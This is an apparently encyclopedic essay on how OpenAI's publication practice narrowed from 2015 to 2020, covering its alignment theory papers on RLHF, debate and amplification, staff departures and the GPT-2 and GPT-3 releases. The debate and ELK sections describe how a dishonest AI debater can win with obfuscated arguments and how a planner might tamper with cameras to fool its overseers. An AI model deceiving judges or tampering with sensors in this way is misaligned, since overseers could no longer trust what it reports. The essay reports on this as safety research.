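# OpenAI's shift from open publication to closed research practice, and what it did to safety research and alignment theory

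## What OpenAI promised to publish, 2015–2018

OpenAI, the American company best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Its founders announced that they would encourage its researchers to publish. By 2023 the company was withholding nearly all technical detail about GPT-4, its new language model, and from 2024 departing staff complained of limits on safety research and on what they could say about it. Whether the world lost much safety research through this change, and whether secrecy was the cause, depends in part on OpenAI's original promise, which was less strict than is commonly believed.

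In the founding announcement, which OpenAI (2015) released on 11 December, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, posts or code, and that the laboratory would share its patents, "if any", with everyone. The founders committed OpenAI to sharing any patents it obtained, but said only that it would encourage publication. It could encourage publishing in general and still refuse it in a given case without breaking its word, and the announcement includes nothing about who would decide such cases or on what grounds.

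Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported a stronger commitment the same day, telling Fortune's readers that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Altman expressed a similar aim in a launch interview with Steven Levy, quoted in Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, saying he wanted AI "made freely available to everyone". But he was talking about AI itself, and a company can let everyone use a system while publishing nothing about how it works.

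The first version of the announcement also included a safety limit. The founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but the page on OpenAI's website now has only "as possible". The original wording appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which quoted it a day later.

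### What "open" can cover

A laboratory can publish some parts of its work and withhold others. It can publish a result, such as a test score, without the method, or describe the method without releasing the code. It can also release the code but withhold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, but the laboratory may still withhold the training details, meaning the data, computing power and settings needed to rebuild it.

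Safety findings can fall into any of these categories. A company may publish tests in which its model misbehaved without revealing how it built the model, or it may reveal how it built the model and withhold the tests. Staff's freedom to speak is a separate matter, since a former employee can describe unpublished work, or a dispute over it, unless a contract forbids that. The founders' sentence covers papers, posts, code and patents, but not weights, training details or what employees may say in public. It does not single out safety findings.

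Publication review is a company's internal check on whether, when and in what form a piece of research may become public. OpenAI's founders had a version of it in mind before the laboratory existed. On 20 November 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong of correspondence from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases. Musk's reply discussed the corporate structure but did not mention the rule.

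A public version followed on an undated "About" page from before 2018, when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff. OpenAI expected in the long term to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The page also explicitly ruled out commercial secrecy, which the founding announcement had not done: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". To outsiders, a review for danger looks the same as a review for trade secrets, because in either case a paper isn't published. Such review now also applies to outside groups assessing OpenAI's models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, have a heading for the publication and disclosure periods that apply to these groups.

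Review will not affect all kinds of safety research equally. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Alignment theory is conceptual or mathematical work on how to achieve this for systems more capable than people. It includes debate and amplification, two early OpenAI proposals for supervising such systems. Empirical safety research uses experiments on existing models to measure or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour. Theorists can often work without access to an unreleased model, and a theoretical paper need reveal little about a product. An experiment on the company's newest system may reveal both its weaknesses and how its engineers trained it. Secrecy is therefore likely to hurt empirical research more than theory. A shortage of time and people is likely to hurt theory more, since theory rarely helps to ship anything.

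Those expectations matter because any fall in output has two rival explanations. The secrecy explanation is that OpenAI's staff did the research and the company held it back, or that they abandoned it because they could not publish it. If that is right, there should be finished or half-finished work inside the company, and authors who remember being refused permission to publish.

If the priorities explanation is right, staff, computing power and attention went elsewhere, and nobody did the research. A more open publication policy would then have released very little.

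### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk to object to the praise he and Altman had given open source in interviews. The correspondent warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well add to the danger, and cited a Slate Star Codex post that made the case at length. Musk forwarded the letter to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on 2 January 2016.

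Sutskever answered within the hour. He took the blog post to be about a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI capability too sudden for anyone else to catch up or respond. If such a jump happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous group with an overwhelming amount of hardware to skip the work of making AI safe and build an unsafe one first. Sutskever accepted this conclusion and wrote that as the laboratory came closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the fruits of AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

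Five minutes later Musk replied with one word: "Yup".

Sutskever's argument justifies withholding knowledge of how to build powerful AI, but it does not justify withholding safety research. He did not mention this limit. If the problem is that making AI safe is harder than making it powerful, then publishing safety research narrows the gap between careful and careless developers. OpenAI drew this distinction publicly two years later.

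The exchange stayed private until 5 March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) released it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. His complaint, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), alleged that the company had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI offered the email as proof that Musk had understood all along that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most human work). OpenAI's post cut the quotation off with an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment. The remark was in the copy of the email released with the post, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* printed it in full.

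Musk's sworn testimony supports the view that openness was a principle rather than a way to hire people. He said he chose the name because "open" stood for "open source", and that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterweight to Google, according to Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's founding papers required it to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The non-profit's early tax filings lend this view some support. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the mission statement for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That phrase was gone by the filing for 2020 at the latest.

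The private correspondence in *OpenAI email archives* mostly suggests otherwise. In June 2015 Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied that he agreed with everything in the message. In November Brockman wanted the launch post to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Three days before the launch, Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The founders had reason to worry about losing recruits, since on launch day Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join.

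In a March 2016 message, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In every case, he wrote, the benefits would go to the world. Musk approved the wording. Sutskever had tied the same policy to recruitment, while Brockman gave a public-spirited reason for it, and both men may have meant what they wrote.

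This evidence suggests that the founders' principle was to spread the benefits of AI widely, and that they treated publication as a policy that served this principle for the time being and helped them recruit staff. But "Yup" is weak evidence of agreement with every claim in the email, and both sides have since chosen their quotations with litigation in mind. No court has settled the question either. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had brought them too late, without ruling on their merits.

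### The Charter's publishing clause

In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short set of principles for its pursuit of AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI committed to providing public goods during the development of AGI, which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". But it expected that concerns about safety and security would lead it to do less "traditional publishing" over time, and that sharing its research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

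In this passage, OpenAI commits only to providing public goods. The rest describes its practice at the time, which was to publish "most" but not all of its research, and forecasts how that would change. The forecast is unusually useful because it gives a reason for the change and a direction for two kinds of research. Traditional publishing, presumably papers and code that let others repeat the work, would decline, and sharing safety research would become more important as that happened. OpenAI did not suggest anywhere in the Charter that its safety research would shrink.

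That is a fair standard for judging what OpenAI did later. OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less about how to build powerful models, so neither the delay of GPT-2 in 2019 nor the silence about GPT-4 in 2023 breaks the Charter merely by being secretive. Whether they break it depends on the reason, and the clause names only safety and security, not competition. But "security" can be read broadly, because guarding a model against thieves and guarding it against rivals take much the same measures. The "About" page's pledge against secrecy for private benefit would have closed that gap, but the Charter has no equivalent. A fall in published safety research would go against the forecast whatever the reason.

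The wording allows the importance of sharing to rise while the amount falls, but a company that thinks something more important and does less of it is failing by its own standards. Earlier in the document, OpenAI makes a firmer commitment to do the research that safe AGI requires and to bring about the "broad adoption" of that research throughout the field, which depends on other laboratories being able to read it.

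The standard has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI treated "safety research" as a single category, so a company could issue a thorough test report with every model, publish no alignment theory, and still claim to have complied. Second, some research counts as both safety and capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the Charter gives no rule for deciding whether to share its details as safety research or withhold them as capabilities research.

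The Charter also provides an early basis for the priorities explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying there takes researchers and computing power, which safety research also needs.

### The clause in 2026

The clause was still in OpenAI's Charter, unchanged, in late June 2026, although most of the practice it described had ended. Two months earlier, on 26 April, OpenAI had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared it with the Charter as if they were new and old versions of the same document, but *Our principles* neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it.

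He says nothing for or against publishing research. He comes closest when he says that OpenAI must make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment", but he doesn't say who will see that work. The transparency he promises is about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He also calls the company's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". That was the kind of safety concern that OpenAI, in its Charter, had expected to reduce its publishing.

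In its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles and linked to Altman's post. The 2018 forecast still formally stands, but the principles the company now cites contain no expectation about how much safety research it will share.

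## The alignment theory OpenAI published, and its authors' departures, 2016–2021

The main ideas of OpenAI's alignment theory appear in three papers from 2017 and 2018, the first of which reports experiments rather than theory. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all three. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), which covered his return as a director. Amodei later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. The two had already worked together on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they later cited for cases where a system pursues a badly chosen target with bizarre results.

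### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that computes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to learn the reward from human comparisons instead. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to judge. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then trains to earn the reward this model predicts.

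The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the model's estimate of the chance that a person will prefer the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Training changes the reward model's numbers until its predictions fit the choices people made. The authors also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

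People keep making comparisons while the system trains, which proved important. When the authors instead collected all the comparisons at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent optimized that part.

The method needed little human feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons, each taking a contractor three to five seconds, brought the system close to the performance it reached with the true reward. On seven Atari games the authors used 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The authors also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward rule, using 900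 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour. For the Atari games they estimated that the labels cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so using fewer comparisons would not have saved much money.

Christiano later told TIME that the next step was to adapt the method to language models. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way of training them to be helpful. It is both safety and capabilities research, an overlap that OpenAI's Charter left unsettled.

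### Debate

A person can choose between two clips only if they can see which is better. With a long proof or a complicated plan, they may miss a flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to point out such flaws.

Two systems receive the same question and each answers it. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which one provided the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes. They learn by playing against each other repeatedly, as the strongest Go programs do. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

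This depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training should push both systems towards it.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue, without listing everything that bears on the choice, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has stopped defending Alaska against Bali. Because each side attacks the weakest point in the other's case, one line of argument can stand in for the enormous tree of arguments they might have had. Similarly, an amateur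 can get a fair idea of which of two professionals is the better Go player by watching a single game.

The authors backed this up with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the problems in a class called P. If a more powerful system proposes an answer x and H only checks it, H can deal with the class NP, which consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Written out, the question q has the answer "yes" if

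∃x H(q, x) = 1

or in words, if there is some x that H accepts. That is as far as a judge can get by checking one system's answers.

Debate adds an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob looks for a reply y that defeats it, and Alice deserves to win if some x survives every possible y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a Go game with a limited number of turns is one such problem. So in theory, if both debaters play perfectly, the same weak judge who could otherwise check only NP answers gets correct answers to anything in PSPACE.

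The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows how this is possible, and it works even with small numbers. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says there are seven. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are four and two, so she claims four and three to reach seven. Bob points to the upper half. Alice now has to divide her three primes between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one each, and she claims one and two. Bob points to 12–15. She claims one prime in 12–13, which is correct, and one in 14–15, which is not. Bob points to 14–15, and Alice has to name the prime. She picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

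The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one of them. Doubling the range adds one exchange, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take about a hundred exchanges, although that range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers. But Bob must know every time which half contains the lie, and for a range that large, he would need to count primes on a scale far beyond any real computer. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. The authors called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

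"AI Safety via Debate" reported one formal experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one right and one wrong. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The dishonest player could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

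Much of that gain came from making the liar name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could change its answer during the game and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This comparison is fairer because the judge again chooses among all ten digits, and debate still helps. The players were also close to ideal. They were not trained to debate, but used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. So the experiment supports the idea that honesty wins when both sides play well and nobody can fake the evidence, but it involved no language and no human judge. The paper's authors did play a similar game informally with photographs of cats and dogs, and found it extremely difficult to lie.

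Much of the paper covers ways debate might fail. Judges may believe whatever they want to hear or lose track of a long argument, and training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous in itself. A year later, Irving was still unsure whether people could judge debates well enough. In *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk on 24 April 2019, Irving (2019) suggested that debate can align systems much more capable than the judge if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but that below it debate makes no progress or ends in disaster. He suspected that humans are near the threshold, but admitted this was mostly an educated guess. He had tried to model it mathematically without a satisfactory result, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to study how people judge.

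### Iterated amplification

Irving and his co-authors came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that a person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to break it into easier ones.

Training repeats two steps. In the first, decomposition, a person splits a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. In the second, often called distillation, the system learns to produce the combined answer on its own. This makes the system slightly better, so in the next round the same person and copies of the improved system can handle slightly harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine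 answers, and does most of that work for them.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a series of imitations. One model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates the person doing a larger task with the first model's help, and so on, until a single model does the work of a huge tree of people, each passing parts of the problem down to others.

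The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Each question divides further into questions about particular routes, groups of passengers, or construction costs. Nobody has a formula for the best transit system, and the method doesn't need one. The way the person asks the questions and weighs the replies determines what counts as a good answer.

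The experiments were much simpler, using five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, the system had a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after some number of shuffles. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples.

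But the researchers used a hand-written program, not people, to split up the problems, because these were problems with known solutions. They acknowledged that the results shed no light on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. That was the harder half of the proposal and the assumption most in need of testing. The experiments did show that the training loop is stable and that it can work without access to the right answers.

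In complexity terms, amplification also reaches PSPACE, through nested subquestions instead of a debate. In practice, amplification relies on a person, or a model imitating one, to find the weak point of an answer by thinking of the right subquestion. Debate gives that job to a powerful opponent, which helps if no human would think of the right subquestion.

By the spring of 2019, according to Irving's slides, OpenAI had four safety subteams. Alignment theory was then at its height, but it was only part of the work of one subteam, Reflection, which was responsible for debate and amplification. Another subteam worked on interpreting the insides of neural networks, a third on robustness, and a fourth, Foresight, on how networks change with scale, partly to predict when AGI might arrive.

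### The trouble with long arguments

Irving's slides also gave an early warning that an argument that works between perfect players may fail between real ones. In his example, Alice says that there are no black swans, since otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob replies that he hasn't found one but that they may still exist. Alice wins the idealized game because a perfect Bob would have found any black swan that existed, but a real Bob may have failed only because black swans are hard to find. Irving listed several ways to deal with this problem and considered none of them sufficient.

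In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem was worse than it had looked. They had tested debate with people as judges and debaters, largely on physics questions, and had fixed many of its faults along the way. One fault was that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so that the opponent could question a version that had not seen the rest of the argument.

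They had no remedy for a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong, and *neither* debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. If the judge checks a single step, it will almost always be correct in either case.

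Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a large number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that it has factors and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and that it has none larger. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which.

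This trick probably wouldn't work, as they admitted, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist. The physics debates were more worrying. As far as they could tell, an obfuscated argument could be built for every physics question they had been studying, and they found no feature that reliably separated these arguments from honest ones. They also described how to build one. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports their answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the argument contains many false premises, and the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

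The game with primes shows the damage to the theory, because it assumed that Bob always knew which half of the range contained the lie. If he has to guess, he has a one in two chance of choosing the correct half at each split, and about a one in a thousand chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial computing power, debate gives trustworthy answers only for problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and occasionally err. This removes most of the promised gain from NP to PSPACE. They expected the same obstacle to limit amplification.

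OpenAI's own researchers had found a serious flaw in debate, which is at least part of why work on it slowed down there. They thought that more experiments with people were unlikely to help, and recommended machine-learning experiments or further theory instead. They published the problem in detail while Christiano still worked at OpenAI, which counts against the idea that the company was suppressing alignment theory at the time. Three years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) at DeepMind offered a partial answer in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designing versions of the game that require far less computing from the honest side.

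### Who left, and why

Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris wrote the debate and amplification papers. All four had left OpenAI about two years or more before it withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, so that decision cannot have caused their departures.

Shlegeris was the first to leave. A footnote to the amplification paper describes his part as work done while at OpenAI, so he had already left by October 2018. Irving, who led the Reflection team, was still at OpenAI in April 2019 but had left by January 2021. He moved to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. His essay *Why I joined AISI* explains his later move to the British government's AI safety institute, but not his move to DeepMind.

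Christiano left at the end of January 2021, around the time Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Three months later, in a question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, he wrote that he had left largely to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment", and that for a variety of reasons OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner if he had not been managing the alignment team after Irving's departure. He was reluctant to speak for the others who left, but wrote that the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", though coincidences had played a part.

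He gave TIME much the same account in a later interview. He left mainly because he wanted to return to theory, which he had trained in. He had spent four years on experiments largely because hardly anyone was doing them and he could help start them at OpenAI. He had less reason to stay once so many of his collaborators had left for Anthropic, and he had also thought a little about influencing policy from outside.

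This fits the priorities explanation better than the secrecy explanation, though not perfectly. Christiano did not complain that anyone had stopped him from publishing. He suggests that OpenAI was a poor place for theory, but he never spelled out the "variety of reasons", and some of them might have concerned openness. OpenAI was also still working on alignment. The practical team he had helped to build continued under Jan Leike, his DeepMind co-author on the 2017 paper, and Christiano still thought it valuable to have strong teams aligning the most advanced models. His remarks do not show why the Anthropic founders left.

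On 26 April 2021, Paul Christiano introduced his new non-profit in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). "For now it's just me", he wrote, and he was working on theory. The centre, known as ARC, published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), that December. The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program that picks the actions with the best-looking predictions. Some of those actions might involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really going on. The model may contain information that the cameras are no longer reliable, but its predicted pictures don't reveal this. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

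Christiano's project at ARC took up the problem that had stalled work on debate. He and Barnes had wanted a way to make a model disclose everything it has learned, but found that much of this knowledge may not have a supporting argument short enough for a person to check. In a question-and-answer thread, Christiano described a single sequence of theoretical work that ran from his early ideas through amplification and its limits to the ARC project. The research remained public after it moved from OpenAI to ARC.

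When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method its researchers had thought of, they could construct a case in which the model would give a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, even though it had the information to answer correctly.

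## From delaying GPT-2 to withholding GPT-4's details, 2019–2023

In 2019, while still publishing its alignment theory freely, OpenAI held back a language model for the first time, delaying the full version of GPT-2 for nine months. A year later it described GPT-3 in detail but did not release the weights. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's weights and nearly everything about how it had built the model. Over this period, its stated reasons changed from misuse alone to a mixture in which competition came first.

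### GPT-2

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from all the words before it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, numbers whose learned values are called weights. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company released a technical paper, some code for generating text and the weights of a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

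OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. Dario Amodei, who had just co-written the debate and amplification papers, also co-wrote the post announcing the decision. In it, OpenAI quoted its Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce publishing, and suggested that this might be an early case. But it called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. OpenAI also knew that some other groups could rebuild the model, but argued that withholding it would keep their number small at first and give researchers time to discuss what such models might do.

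In May OpenAI adopted a plan to release the versions of GPT-2 in order of size, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, while giving selected partners early access to the larger ones. That month it released the second-smallest version, which had about 350 million parameters, partly because many other groups could already train something as capable. It also published part of the training data, and a large collection of GPT-2's output so that researchers could build tools to detect it. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported that OpenAI released the full model, with its code and weights, on 5 November.

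People disagreed at once about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to people who had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without ruining public life. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release because its author thought that side had received little careful thought. The post took no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong.

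OpenAI's follow-up work supported both sides of the debate over delaying GPT-2. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. But by then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large, so withholding GPT-2 was not going to protect anyone for long.

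When it released the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some talk of using the model for spam and phishing. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school of international studies, had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the medium one. The last increase in size had therefore added little credibility, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model.

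Detection was the weak point, because OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and at that accuracy most of the posts it flagged could still be human-written. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. At that rate, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

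The lack of misuse does not prove that the delay was unnecessary, because the delay may have prevented misuse. OpenAI also admitted at the time that it couldn't know of every threat. But the public had been using the 774-million-parameter version for over two months, and readers found its text almost as convincing as the full model's. This makes it more likely that the danger was small to begin with, as Altman concluded in 2026.

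The delay in releasing GPT-2 did little harm to safety research and probably led to some new work. Four universities and institutes had early access to the model and used it to study persuasion, extremism, bias and detection. OpenAI also released its detector, even though doing so would help people evade it. The company was withholding a model for safety reasons while publishing more about safety, much as its Charter had predicted.

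### Investors and Microsoft

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and salaries, more than it thought a non-profit could raise. The new company could take investment, but its first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. A TechCrunch reporter guessed that OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward".

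Investors and employees had to sign agreements stating that OpenAI's duty to the Charter came before their own financial stakes. OpenAI also said it was focusing on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI, but it launched a commercial product fifteen months later.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to OpenAI (2019). It also became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict with the founding ideals, telling Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology. As he described it, the arrangement did not forbid publishing. But a licence is worth less if competitors can read how to build the same thing. OpenAI had given up little by publishing its methods before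 the deal, but now doing so could reduce its licensing income.

### GPT-3

OpenAI still described GPT-3 in detail. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the number of layers, layer width, batch size and learning rate for it and seven smaller models. They named the five sources of training text and the share of each. A filtered copy of much of the public web supplied 60%, and the rest came from better-edited web pages, two collections of books and Wikipedia. They also identified the chips, Nvidia V100s in a cluster provided by Microsoft, and reported that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

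Readers could do a good deal with this. A common rule of thumb for such models puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model reads. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Anyone with that much hardware could estimate what a copy would cost, and a safety researcher could ask how a fault changed across eight models of known size.

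In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive the reply. Nobody outside the company could examine the model itself. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, though it began as a free two-month private test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

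OpenAI gave three main reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the model. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, and another was control over how the model was used. In the announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, the company promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or radicalization. It argued that an API was "inherently safer" because nobody can change the terms of access to a model that has already been released.

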